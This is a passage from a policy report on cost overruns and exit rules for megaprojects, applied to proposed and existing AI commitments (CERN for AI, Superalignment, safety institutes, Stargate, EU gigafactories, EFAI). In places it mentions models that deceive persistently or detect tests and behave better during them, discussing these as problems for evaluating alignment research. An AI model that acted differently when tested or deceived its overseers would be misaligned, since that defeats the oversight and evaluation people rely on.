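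All this took less than a year, whereas British ministers argued about Concorde for a decade. But the project continued, and the reform changed only who ran it. Frégnac adds that managers revised many of the objectives along the way and that the Commission often replaced its expert reviewers, so nobody measured progress against a consistent standard. Without one, the Commission would have struggled to judge whether to stop the project, though it had the power to do so.

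By 2023 the project had produced about 3,000 publications and technical reports, but not the promised simulation. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* credits it with a highly detailed brain atlas, a shared computing service called EBRAINS and a computer modelled on networks of neurons. Frégnac acknowledges impressive work but finds the results disappointing for the money, because the main ideas in the field have hardly changed. He took part in the project's first phase and had helped run smaller research networks that it absorbed, so he is well informed but not neutral.

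### The James Webb Space Telescope

American astronomers ranked the James Webb Space Telescope as their top priority in 2000. When it was only an idea, its estimated cost was $500 million, according to Science News' *Star Cents*. NASA developed the technologies the telescope needed from 2002 to 2008, before formally committing to a budget and a launch date. In July 2008 it approved a total cost of nearly $5 billion and a launch in June 2014, and its managers believed they had a 70% chance of meeting both.

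The project had no chance of staying within its budget, according to NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010). Its managers had left known problems out of the budget, and their figures merely repeated an earlier budget request. NASA's independent estimators had produced a total about half a billion dollars higher, but senior managers approved the lower figure. They added a reserve, but most of it was for later years, when it would be too late to prevent delays.

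Attempts to control spending then made the telescope more expensive. When money ran short, managers postponed work to stay within the annual budget. The panel found that postponed work typically cost two to three times as much, because other tasks had to wait for it. In 2008 the project postponed $50–70 million of work, which at that rate would have cost $100–210 million later.

The project rated its own costs "red" in seven of the nine quarterly reports after approval, but NASA's leaders thought the contractor was spending too freely and did not realise that the estimate itself was wrong. In June 2010 Senator Barbara Mikulski asked for the independent review. The panel estimated the total cost at $6.5 billion and the earliest launch date as September 2015.

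In July 2011 a House subcommittee proposed cancelling the telescope. Congress restored the money that November, with an $8 billion cap on development costs. NASA launched the telescope in December 2021, and it has since observed some of the earliest known galaxies. The total cost was about $10 billion.

In 2010 the panel reported bad news about the telescope's cost, but it called the technical performance "commendable and often excellent" and said engineers had already solved the main technological problems. It estimated that finishing would take another $2.9 billion, so Congress had to decide whether a working telescope was worth that much. The true figure was roughly twice this corrected estimate.

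A telescope has no market price, so nobody can prove that the result was worth $10 billion. The money could also have paid for other science, and SpaceNews reported in 2010 that the overrun threatened other astronomy missions. Astronomers had reaffirmed the telescope's importance that year without knowing its final cost. An honest estimate in 2000 might have stopped the project before it began, as in Hirschman's account of the hiding hand.

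### What a spending limit would have stopped

How large these overruns look depends on the baseline. Groves remembered that in September 1942 the whole Manhattan Project was supposed to cost less than $100 million, according to an extract from his memoir in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025). Without adjustment for inflation, the final costs compare with the estimates as follows:

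| Estimate | Amount | Final cost divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, September 1942 | under $100 million | over 20 |
| Manhattan Project, December 1942 | $400 million | 5 |
| Webb telescope, as an idea | $500 million | 20 |
| Webb telescope, July 2008 | nearly $5 billion | about 2 |

A rule of cancelling any programme that reached twice its approved budget would have stopped the Manhattan Project well before it had a working bomb, and might have stopped the telescope shortly before launch. It would probably not have stopped the Fifth Generation and Human Brain projects, because their main problem was their results rather than overspending.

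A cost overrun measures the error in the forecast, not the value of the result. Suppose a programme costs 10 instead of the expected 5. If the result is worth 50, the overrun reduces the gain from 45 to 40. If the result is worth 8, the overrun turns a gain of 3 into a loss of 2. Cancelling the programme worth 50 halfway through because its cost had doubled would be a much larger mistake than the forecast was.

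But a funder also has to pay for the programmes that fail. If only one in five succeeds and each costs 10, a success has to be worth more than 50 for the funder to gain overall. People remember the Manhattan Project and the Webb telescope because they worked, so these examples don't show how often such programmes succeed. An official who cites them to defend an overrun still needs evidence that the programme is likely to work, as the panel had for Webb.

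### Committing to a goal or to a method

The contrast between the Manhattan and Fifth Generation projects suggests that sponsors should commit to a goal and leave the method open. When the plutonium gun failed, Groves and Oppenheimer could switch to implosion without giving up the bomb. The Japanese researchers had no such alternative, because abandoning logic programming would have meant abandoning most of the project.

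Sponsors can't always neatly separate commitment to a goal from commitment to a method. Markram's goal was to simulate the brain, but neuroscientists who wanted to understand the brain saw simulation as one method among several, and they objected when the project cut the others. A sponsor can tell which kind of commitment it is making by asking whether the programme would end if the chosen approach failed but the problem still looked solvable. If it would, the sponsor has committed to a method.

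Committing to a single method sometimes works well. NASA built one design for the Webb telescope, but it developed the riskiest technologies before settling the budget. The graphene project committed to one material and looked for uses for it. Frégnac reports that the project delivered 60–70% of the specific applications it had promised, with the same funder, planned budget and period as the Human Brain Project. He credits its focus on technology and industry. Its task may also have been easier because graphene already existed.

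Four famous programmes are too few to settle the question. They took place in different countries and fields, one of them during a world war, and any of these differences could explain the results. Knowing the outcome also affects whether people see a change of plan as flexibility or drift. The Manhattan Project changed its target and the Human Brain Project changed its objectives, but only the second has a reputation for drift. Klein's larger set of cases also favours leaving the method open, though he too knew which programmes had succeeded when he studied them.

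Funding alternatives costs much less in some fields than in others. The implosion group needed scientists and explosives, while a second way of making bomb material needed a factory. An alignment programme that spent mostly on salaries could support many approaches at once. If each approach needed its own frontier-scale training run, the programme might not be able to afford even two.

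## Proposals for large AI institutions and the objections to them

The most detailed proposal for a "CERN for AI" comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It would fund many research approaches and a frontier-scale computing cluster at the same time. In 2024 the think tank estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, and in January 2025 it published a design for the institution. American writers have proposed projects run by the US government or by a growing group of companies and countries. Most of these plans give far less detail about how to end the project than about how to start it.

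### The European laboratory

The 2024 version, by Juijn and colleagues, suggested three to ten research programmes on methods that companies neglect, and left the governance for later. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) modelled the governance on ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives programme directors a budget and considerable freedom for a limited time. A new director would spend three months defending a plan in front of independent experts. An approved programme would run for five to seven years, with outside reviews at agreed checkpoints.

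Political representatives of the member countries would form the laboratory's board, with votes partly weighted by each country's payments. The board could replace the executive director and would receive quarterly reports, but would stay out of daily decisions. Two expert groups would advise the board and audit the laboratory. The board would work "without formal external oversight". Whether that makes the laboratory unaccountable depends on whether the board counts as an outside body. It would be separate from the management and have both information and power, but its member governments would also have launched the laboratory and might not want to admit a mistake.

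The blueprint covers how to expel a member and what could end a programme, but it gives no condition for closing the laboratory. The legal form might supply one, because Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a joint undertaking, a type of EU body for public-private research, and the regulation behind existing joint undertakings allows for winding them up. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. If that meant two-thirds and closure counted as a major decision, members with just over a third of the votes could keep a failing laboratory open. If members instead had to renew the laboratory by the same majority every few years, that minority could close it.

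The programmes would also outlast their initial funding. Petropoulos and colleagues expect this money to support the first round of programmes, which run for five to seven years, but the 2024 estimate includes only three years of salaries and energy, and AI chips last about four years. A programme that began in the first year would be about half finished when governments had to find more money. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore want long commitments like those at CERN, whose members promise at least seven years of funding. Governments deciding whether to keep funding half-finished programmes would be in the position of the funder in the soft budget constraint models.

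Writers at the Centre for Future Generations have partly changed their minds about size. In a 2024 op-ed, *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*, Bálint Pataki and Max Reddel wrote that "bigger is better" in AI investment. In the blueprint a few months later, they and their co-authors cited the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with comparatively little money, and warned against assuming that the richest developer would win. They also moved away from the single talent hub of the 2024 version, and would let partner institutions across Europe carry out less sensitive programmes. They still ask for €30–35 billion, but if money buys less of an advantage than they first thought, the threshold may be lower and a smaller first stage easier to defend.

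### American plans for a single project

The economist Samuel Hammond wanted the US government to build more powerful models than companies could afford. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he proposed compelling the leading AI companies to join a project under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. Companies could continue low-risk work, but would have to disclose riskier work and accept audits. The largest training runs could take place only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. Researchers there would study dangerous abilities years before models that powerful made commercial sense.

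Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough for the project, at a time when the highest estimate of the cost of training GPT-4 was $200 million. That sum would no longer give the project much of a lead over companies, since in January 2025 Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. Hammond set no date for reviewing the project and no terms for closing it, though he thought it might produce solid grounds for shutting down the development of such AI altogether.

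In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes a merged frontier project that would start small, but he gives no budget for it. Companies and countries would first build secure chips and data centres together, then pool their safety research, and only then jointly build systems far beyond human ability. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3%. Some promises would take effect only once enough others had signed up.

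None of these steps is a large upfront bet, and the early work on security would be useful even if few companies joined. The main benefit Brundage wants, however, is one project so far ahead that it can slow down whenever safety requires it, which is possible only if most of the leading developers have joined. By then they would have merged teams and shared secrets, so a series of small, reversible steps could end in a commitment that is very hard to reverse.

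Brundage concedes that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He thinks people should discuss how to wind it down before it starts, but he does not suggest a method. He is also not certain that the overall plan is right.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most developed rules for stopping. It sets out how to limit the risks if the US government centralises work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task, but takes no position on whether the government should do so. The project would continually assess how hard it is to align such systems. Persistent deception by models would suggest that alignment is hard, and remedies that kept working as models grew would suggest that it is easier. If the evidence became bad enough, the project's leaders could give up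 the race and turn to diplomacy.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. Congress would set up a board of technical experts, which would vote before and after the main training run, before staff used the model internally, and before the model gained access to more systems. The developers would have to show that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse expects this to cause pauses, because nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's.

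These rules reverse the default under the Concorde treaty, where work continued unless both governments agreed to stop. But the board would judge only technical safety, so a safe project could pass every checkpoint even if it was years late and far over budget.

### Whether a laboratory would help

Some advocates of an AI treaty consider a CERN for AI a distraction. They complain that the name covers very different things: a merger of the leading companies combined with a pause, a new laboratory that tries to catch up with them, or a centre for safety research. They think the merger would make AI safer but will not happen, because the companies are bitter rivals. They consider a new laboratory politically realistic, but expect that it would probably stay two or three generations behind and do little for safety. A research centre, they argue, would not change anyone's incentives. They want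 governments instead to agree on red lines that no developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance.

This argument assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. Juijn and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI trustworthy, so they would have a reason to want the research even if governments signed a treaty. The argument is also unrelated to overruns, since it would apply to a laboratory that opened on time and within budget.

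It is also unclear how much the laboratory distracts people from the treaty. Many of the laboratory's supporters worry mainly about Europe's economy and dependence on American technology, while the treaty appeals mostly to people worried about catastrophe. If ministers dropped the laboratory, they might put the money into chip factories instead.

Hoos and Irgens, who lead a European association of AI laboratories, have the opposite complaint. They say the European Commission has used CERN's name for a set of supercomputers and research grants that lack what made CERN succeed, including a treaty, purely public funding, and both a scientific and a political delegate from each country. Petropoulos and colleagues also depart from CERN's model, since they would accept private money and put only political representatives on the board. They reject a treaty as too slow, and point out that EuroHPC,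 the EU's supercomputing body, was operating ten months after it was proposed. A joint undertaking like EuroHPC might also be easier to leave than a treaty organisation, though that would depend on its terms.

### The dispute over megaprojects

Effective altruists, who try to use money and careers to do as much good as possible, had a similar debate in 2021. Benjamin Todd, who ran the careers charity 80,000 Hours, called for more "megaprojects" that could use about $100 million a year, ten times what most of the movement's projects were designed to spend. Critics replied that megaprojects were notorious for failing and going over budget. They preferred to start many small projects and expand the ones that worked.

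Defenders answered that Flyvbjerg and others had mostly studied dams, bridges and similar construction, and that Todd's projects were smaller. The difference in size is smaller than it appears. At a discount rate of 8%, spending $100 million a year indefinitely has a present value of $1.25 billion (100 ÷ 0.08), enough to meet the usual definition of a megaproject. The difference in type matters more, but the record also includes thousands of IT projects, some of which had the most extreme overruns. Critics suggested that the common features of troubled projects are many parties and a plan that is hard to carry out in stages.

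Someone who had proposed underground shelters for surviving a catastrophe accepted that the objection applied to the shelters, because construction would be a large part of their cost. The person who had asked for ideas changed the question to cover projects that could grow to $100 million rather than ones that would cost that much from the start. This removed most of the disagreement, but only by leaving out threshold commitments.

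Later supporters of large projects have been more careful about what makes them worthwhile. *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* warns against valuing a project for how much money it can absorb instead of how much good it does. *exploring big goal projects* argues that large projects can carry less risk per dollar if they have a well-defined goal, such as reducing the harm from lead contamination in 50 countries. However, there is no test for whether an AI system is aligned that is comparable to measuring lead in a patient's blood.

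Defenders in 2021 also argued that a few successes could make up for many failures. Petropoulos and colleagues take a similar view and would be satisfied if about 10% of the laboratory's programmes met their goals. This approach works better for a funder with many programmes than for one with few. If each programme has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, there is a 35% chance that ten programmes will all fail (0.9^10). With three programmes, the chance is 73%.

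A low expected success rate also makes it hard to tell when the whole plan has failed. If ten programmes all failed, supporters could fairly say that this would happen about a third of the time even if their 10% estimate was right. The chance that every programme fails drops below 5% only after 29 have been tried. With ten programmes at a time, each lasting at least five years, that would take about fifteen years. Governments that wanted to decide sooner would have to judge programmes by their progress as well as their final results.

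### Comparing three kinds of commitment

Evidence from past megaprojects applies much more to some AI proposals than to others. The table compares an inspectorate, a shared laboratory that trains frontier models, and an alignment research programme that spends most of its money on salaries.

| Feature | Inspectorate | Shared laboratory | Alignment research programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it start small? | Yes in staff, perhaps not in membership | Only with difficulty | Yes, one team at a time |
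| Lead time | Short for voluntary inspections, long for a treaty | Long, because it needs a finished cluster | Short for early findings, unknown for a solution |
| Main contracts | Treaty and inspection agreements | Chips, power, buildings and member funding | Salaries and grants |
| How visible is failure? | Low until someone discovers a violation | High if it aims to compete, low if it aims at trustworthiness | Low |
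| Who could close it? | Member states together, though one important state could cripple it by leaving | Members together, under whatever voting rule they adopt | Often a single funder |

An inspectorate is the proposal least like a dam or a railway. It needs people and instruments more than large buildings, and it could begin with a few data centres, but its rules may achieve little unless they bind every leading developer. It could also fail without anyone noticing. If it found no violations, it might be deterring them or missing them, and its members could pay a modest annual fee for years without knowing which. The inactive international organisations that Julia Gray counted are therefore a better warning than cost overruns.

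Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate project at a national laboratory to develop better tools for detecting violations. The project would not need access to the most powerful models, so it could begin before any government had signed a treaty.

The shared laboratory is much closer to a conventional megaproject. Three years of running costs make up only €7 billion of the €31.5 billion in the 2024 budget. If governments bought all the equipment in the first year and stopped at the end of it, they would save about €4.7 billion in running costs, or 15% of the budget, and recover whatever they could sell the equipment for. If the chips and networking cost €18 billion and lose their value evenly over four years, they are worth €13.5 billion after one year but only €4.5 billion after three.

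The laboratory should therefore be easier to abandon than a half-built dam, especially early on. But the resale value of its equipment depends on why the laboratory fails. Other companies will want the chips if its researchers fall behind, but if demand for AI collapses, the equipment may lose its value along with the laboratory.

The contracts could also make it harder to leave. Petropoulos and colleagues hope for long-term pricing agreements with data-centre companies, and suggest that host countries could finance some of the infrastructure. Both would reduce the other members' initial payments, but a supplier or host country would probably want compensation if the laboratory closed early.

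### Why alignment research is cheap to stop but hard to judge

Juijn and colleagues budget €500,000 a year for each member of the laboratory's staff. At that rate, an alignment programme with 200 researchers would cost €100 million a year. Even if closing it meant paying everyone for another year, the funder would lose at most €100 million and would have no half-built equipment to dispose of.

The same cost structure limits how large the programme can become. *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* argues that charities are more likely to reach $100 million a year if their staff do something other than desk work. Spending on computing could lift this limit. Juijn and colleagues expect further progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, to need a lot of computing, and in Hammond's proposal researchers would train enormous models to study them. A programme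 that used this much computing would be about as hard to stop as the laboratory.

Restarting even a small programme could be harder than stopping it. The researchers would find other jobs, and a government that changed its mind might struggle to replace them. EuroHPC managed to add only 21 staff in 2023, and cited a shortage of specialists as one reason. A funder should therefore want good evidence of failure before breaking up a capable team.

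That evidence will often be ambiguous. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the AI company Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If a programme has no solution after five years, the problem may be unsolvable, the approach may be wrong, or the researchers may need more time. The funder should stop in the first case, change the approach in the second and continue in the third.

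Success can also be misleading, because some models can detect tests and may behave better during them. Suppose half of a programme's methods work. A method that works passes the test 95% of the time, while one that does not work passes 60% of the time because the model detects the test. A pass raises the chance that a method works from 50% to only 61%, but a fail lowers it to 11%. On these numbers, a funder has good reason to drop a method that fails but only weak reason to spend much more on one that passes.

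Few outsiders are qualified to help with such decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Many of the people who know the subject work in the field, so their jobs may depend on the decision. A government could end a small alignment programme far more easily than Britain could have left Concorde, but it might keep funding the programme for years because nobody could show that it had failed.

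## What has become of large AI commitments since 2023

OpenAI ended the best-known corporate alignment programme within a year, before anyone could show whether it was working. Since 2023, governments and companies have set up AI safety institutes, promised enormous data centres and launched a shared European laboratory. Most of these commitments are now old enough to compare with the original announcements.

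### Two alignment programmes

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then have it do much of the remaining work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

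The promise was vaguer than it sounded, because it could mean a fifth of the secured computing power every year or one year's fifth spread over four years. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured could do 100 units of work a year. The team would get 20 units a year on the first reading and 5 on the second. Either way, its share would shrink as OpenAI added computing power. If the total doubled every year, the team's share in the fourth year would be 2.5% on the first reading and about 0.6% on the second.

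In December 2023 the team published its first major result. To simulate people supervising a system smarter than themselves, the researchers had trained GPT-4 using a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 ended up close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. The method did much worse at teaching GPT-4 which chatbot answers people prefer.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups, so the research may have continued without the team.

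OpenAI probably failed to keep its promise of chips for alignment research because other teams wanted them. Nobody had shown that the research was failing. The same chips could train commercial models, so OpenAI gave up something valuable for as long as it kept the promise. The half-built parts of Concorde had no comparable alternative use.

The commitment was also unaccountable, since no outside body could both find out how much computing power the team received and make OpenAI provide more. Weak outside control made this promise easier to break, whereas it helped Concorde and the Manhattan Project to continue.

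Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder modelled on DARPA, has changed its alignment programme but not ended it. The programme, Safeguarded AI, started in 2024 with a budget of £59 million and aims to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. In the original design, people would model some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and define which outcomes are unsafe. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that the risk of an unsafe outcome was below a set limit. A simpler program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the system that wrote it.

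ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and practical applications, and funded it in stages. It planned to give £18 million to a new organisation to do the machine learning. In late 2025 it dropped that plan and put more emphasis on the mathematical tools, because general-purpose commercial models had improved faster than it expected. Changing course cost little because ARIA had not yet paid for the organisation. It had also committed mainly to a goal rather than to particular methods, so it could let companies supply one of them.

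ARIA is harder to close than its programmes. The 2022 law that created the agency prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years, though they still set its budget. The law also exempts ARIA from freedom of information requests, but government auditors can examine its accounts. A programme director can change course quickly, but the exemption leaves outsiders with less information to argue that a director should.

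### The British and American safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with initial funding of £100 million. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, received $10 million from Congress for 2024. They are the closest existing bodies to the inspectorate that some treaty advocates want, though neither was a megaproject. Both rely mostly on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily.

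In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its work on cyber and weapons risks but also became responsible for assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

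Both changes followed a change of government, as Lewis's work on American agencies would suggest. The British change came 15 months after the body was announced, and the American change came after 19 months. Both bodies still test AI models.

In July 2025 the British institute also announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research, which it runs with partners in several countries.

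Elected governments could see what both institutes were doing and redirected them within months of taking office, so neither institute is entrenched or unaccountable. But nobody had published evidence that the dropped work was failing, and researchers who want to study a risk for ten years may reasonably worry about the next election.

### Stargate

The largest planned investment in this field is Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American AI infrastructure with partners including OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. President Trump announced it in January 2025, according to eucrim's *European AI Associations Call for European AI Sovereignty*. The companies said they would begin investing $100 billion immediately and the rest over four years.

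Six months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI and SoftBank disagreed about important terms, including where to build, and had cut their near-term goal to one small data centre by the end of the year. But in September 2025 the companies announced five more American sites and put the planned investment at more than $400 billion over three years. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a planned expansion of the first site, at Abilene in Texas, and that Meta was considering renting the space.

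It is hard to tell whether Stargate is on course, because OpenAI has used the name for data centres outside the original partnership. If partners promise ten sites and finish four, and one of them then builds six more with another company under the same name, the total reaches ten although the partnership has stalled. To measure an overrun or shortfall, an outsider would need to know which sites and whose money the original $500 billion included.

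Meta's interest in the Abilene space supports the view that AI infrastructure is easier to abandon than a half-built dam, at least while demand is strong. Long contracts make it harder to abandon. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. OpenAI's revenue at the time was a small fraction of the annual payments. A supplier that borrows and builds to meet such a contract cannot easily release the customer, even though the customer may be unable to pay.

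Investors and lenders would bear the first losses. Taxpayers could also bear some if a government decided the companies were too important to fail and rescued them. If the companies expected a rescue, they would have a soft budget constraint even without a promise of public money.

### The EU gigafactories

The European Commission's plan began in February 2025 with the promise of a €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. EUbusiness reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" in the announcement. No binding terms existed then, and in June 2026 EuroHPC JU was still warning companies in its slides for *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) that every detail was preliminary and created no rights.

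When the formal call opened on 30 July 2026, the plan had grown to as many as seven sites and about €30 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that about €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, making it about four times as powerful as the largest data centres now running in the EU.

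The total grew because the Commission added sites, not because costs overran. The first plan allowed €5 billion per site and the second about €4.3 billion, which left less room for error. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that a site needs at least €4–5 billion, so seven sites would cost €28–35 billion or more.

Only about 7% of the €30 billion is firm. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, and member states must at least match it. Another €4 billion of EU money depends on the budget for the years after 2027. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports limits for individual sites that add up to the same €5 billion of EU money: up to €500 million for each of four sites and up to €1 billion for each of three larger ones.

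The public bodies will also not pay for construction. Open Future explains that EU law allowed them either to contribute to the building costs or to promise to buy computing time once a site was running, and that the tender uses the second method. The EU will buy computing time worth at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and member states will buy at least as much as the EU. If a larger site's equipment cost €4 billion, the consortium would have to raise the full amount first. If the EU then bought the maximum and the states matched it, the consortium could expect to sell them about €1.4 billion of computing time.

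This protects taxpayers better than the Concorde treaty did. If a site costs more than expected to build, the consortium must cover the extra cost, and if it never opens, there is no computing time to buy. The protection would be weaker if a consortium ran out of money halfway, because ministers who had called the site essential to European independence might rescue it.

A site could also make money without serving its purpose. The tender lets very large foreign cloud companies act as main customers, especially at the start, because European demand may not fill the sites. Open Future points out that the EU wants to depend less on these same companies. If American companies rented most of a gigafactory for years, its owners might be satisfied even though the political case for it had failed. The site would then be entrenched, with no sign of that failure in its accounts.

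Private investors seemed keen at first. Von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming" in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported 76 expressions of interest before the formal tender. But an expression of interest commits a company to far less than a bid, which commits it to raising billions. Investors also have a reason to build elsewhere. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026).

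EuroHPC JU's launch notice (2026) set an original deadline of 12 November for AI gigafactory bids. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC JU's official page, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), announced an extension on 5 November and now also lists 4 February 2027.

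The lack of offers in October is weaker evidence than it appears, because the deadline was still three weeks away and companies bidding for a contract this large have little reason to submit early. The later date matters more, because the organisers wanted to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running by mid-2028, the target given in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). If bids arrive in February, the organisers will have much less time to do both.

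Member states are arguing over how much the EU should spend on competitiveness from 2028 to 2034. That dispute has kept the plan from getting fully under way, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). The budget negotiations give governments a chance to reconsider before they commit most of the public money. But the new budget is due to start in January 2028, about six months before the first sites are supposed to open, so governments will probably have to decide on the expansion before they know whether anyone wants to use what they have already bought.

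The plan is late and partly unfunded, but it is not yet a case of escalation. The Commission raised the number of sites when it had many expressions of interest and no evidence that bidders would stay away. We will learn more from what it does if the February deadline passes without enough good bids. Raising the public share could be sensible if companies had customers but could not borrow cheaply enough. If they also lacked customers, it would look much more like escalation.

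### The European Future AI Initiative

The newest commitment is a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory has over €1 billion of initial funding, and Telecompaper expects it to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

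Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory funded mostly by private commitments, which total €800 million over five years. Even the full €1 billion, spread over five years, would be €200 million a year, less than 2% of the annual spending that Juijn and colleagues proposed for their CERN for AI.

EFAI may have started at least eight months late. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) described an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission to launch a non-profit laboratory in the first quarter of 2026, and judging by its sponsors and design, EFAI is probably that project under a new name. According to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, it more than doubles in eight months (3.5^(8/12) ≈ 2.3), so a fixed budget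 would cover less than half as much of the cost as it would have on the original date.

EFAI's terms for review and exit matter more than its size, because its founders can still set them easily. They launched it before fixing each country's exact contribution, according to Paperjam's *IA*, so they have probably not settled what a country would owe if it left. The laboratory's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, who heads a Polish research institute (Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026)). Advisers may be the first to notice that the research is going badly, but their advice alone would not make the laboratory accountable.

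CFG's account of the earlier plan does include a form of exit, in which the laboratory would hand successful projects to companies once "private capital can take over". A project that produces modest papers every year but never attracts a company would have no such exit, and most research is more likely to end up this way than as a major success or an outright failure.

Private funders supply roughly four-fifths of the announced sum and, depending on their contracts, could leave more easily than governments. If several withdrew, the seven countries would have to replace the money, shrink the laboratory or close it. EFAI could therefore end early even if every government still supported it. This dependence also gives the private funders some power to demand results, although they may want commercial results more than reliable or safe models.

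### Entrenchment or early retreat

The table compares what sponsors first promised with what they have done since. Spending is hardest to establish, because several sponsors mix new money with existing budgets or publish only announcements.

| Commitment | Promised | Spent or firmly committed | First major change | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | 20% of OpenAI's secured computing power | Far less, according to Fortune | Team dissolved after 10 months | OpenAI |
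| UK safety institute | £100m for the original taskforce | Public funding has continued | New name and narrower remit after 15 months | UK government |
| US safety institute | No fixed total | $10m for 2024 | New name and remit after 19 months | US government |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Grants made in stages | £18m organisation dropped in under two years | ARIA |
| Stargate | Up to $500bn | No reliable total | Near-term plan cut after 6 months | The partners |
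| EU gigafactories | €20bn for four sites | €1bn of EU money, to be matched by states | Seven sites and €30bn by month 17 | European Commission |
| EFAI | Over €1bn | €800m of private pledges | None yet | None yet |

All six of the older commitments changed substantially within two years, and none is clearly entrenched. Superalignment is the only one its sponsor abandoned outright. So far, sponsors of large AI commitments have more often changed or dropped a promise early than kept funding a failure.

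This flexibility is less reassuring than it looks, because few of the changes were made because of evidence about the work. OpenAI ended a programme whose research had barely begun, and the two governments changed their institutes' remits mainly for political reasons. Stargate's partners disagreed over terms and sites. Only ARIA clearly changed its plan because it had learned something about the technology. A sponsor who drops projects for reasons unrelated to their merits will sometimes drop a bad one, but not reliably.

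Pulling back early can also waste as much as persisting. An alignment programme that gets a quarter of the computing power it needs to test its methods on advanced models may produce almost nothing.

The record also contains hardly any large upfront commitments of the kind the warning concerns. The safety institutes and Safeguarded AI were small from the start. Most of the gigafactory money depends on future budgets or private investors, and EFAI's member states have not fixed their shares. OpenAI could take back Superalignment's chips without breaking a contract. None of these sponsors had signed anything like the Concorde treaty, so their freedom to change course is weak evidence about sponsors who have.

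Six cases are also too few to rule out a serious risk. If 30% of such commitments eventually became entrenched, there would be a 12% chance of finding none among six independent cases (0.7^6). The rate would have to exceed about 39% for that chance to fall below 5%. Even this calculation overstates what the six cases show, because it treats them as a random sample that has had time to go wrong. They are all well known, some partly because their plans changed. A programme that had simply continued for three years without useful results would probably not be on the list.

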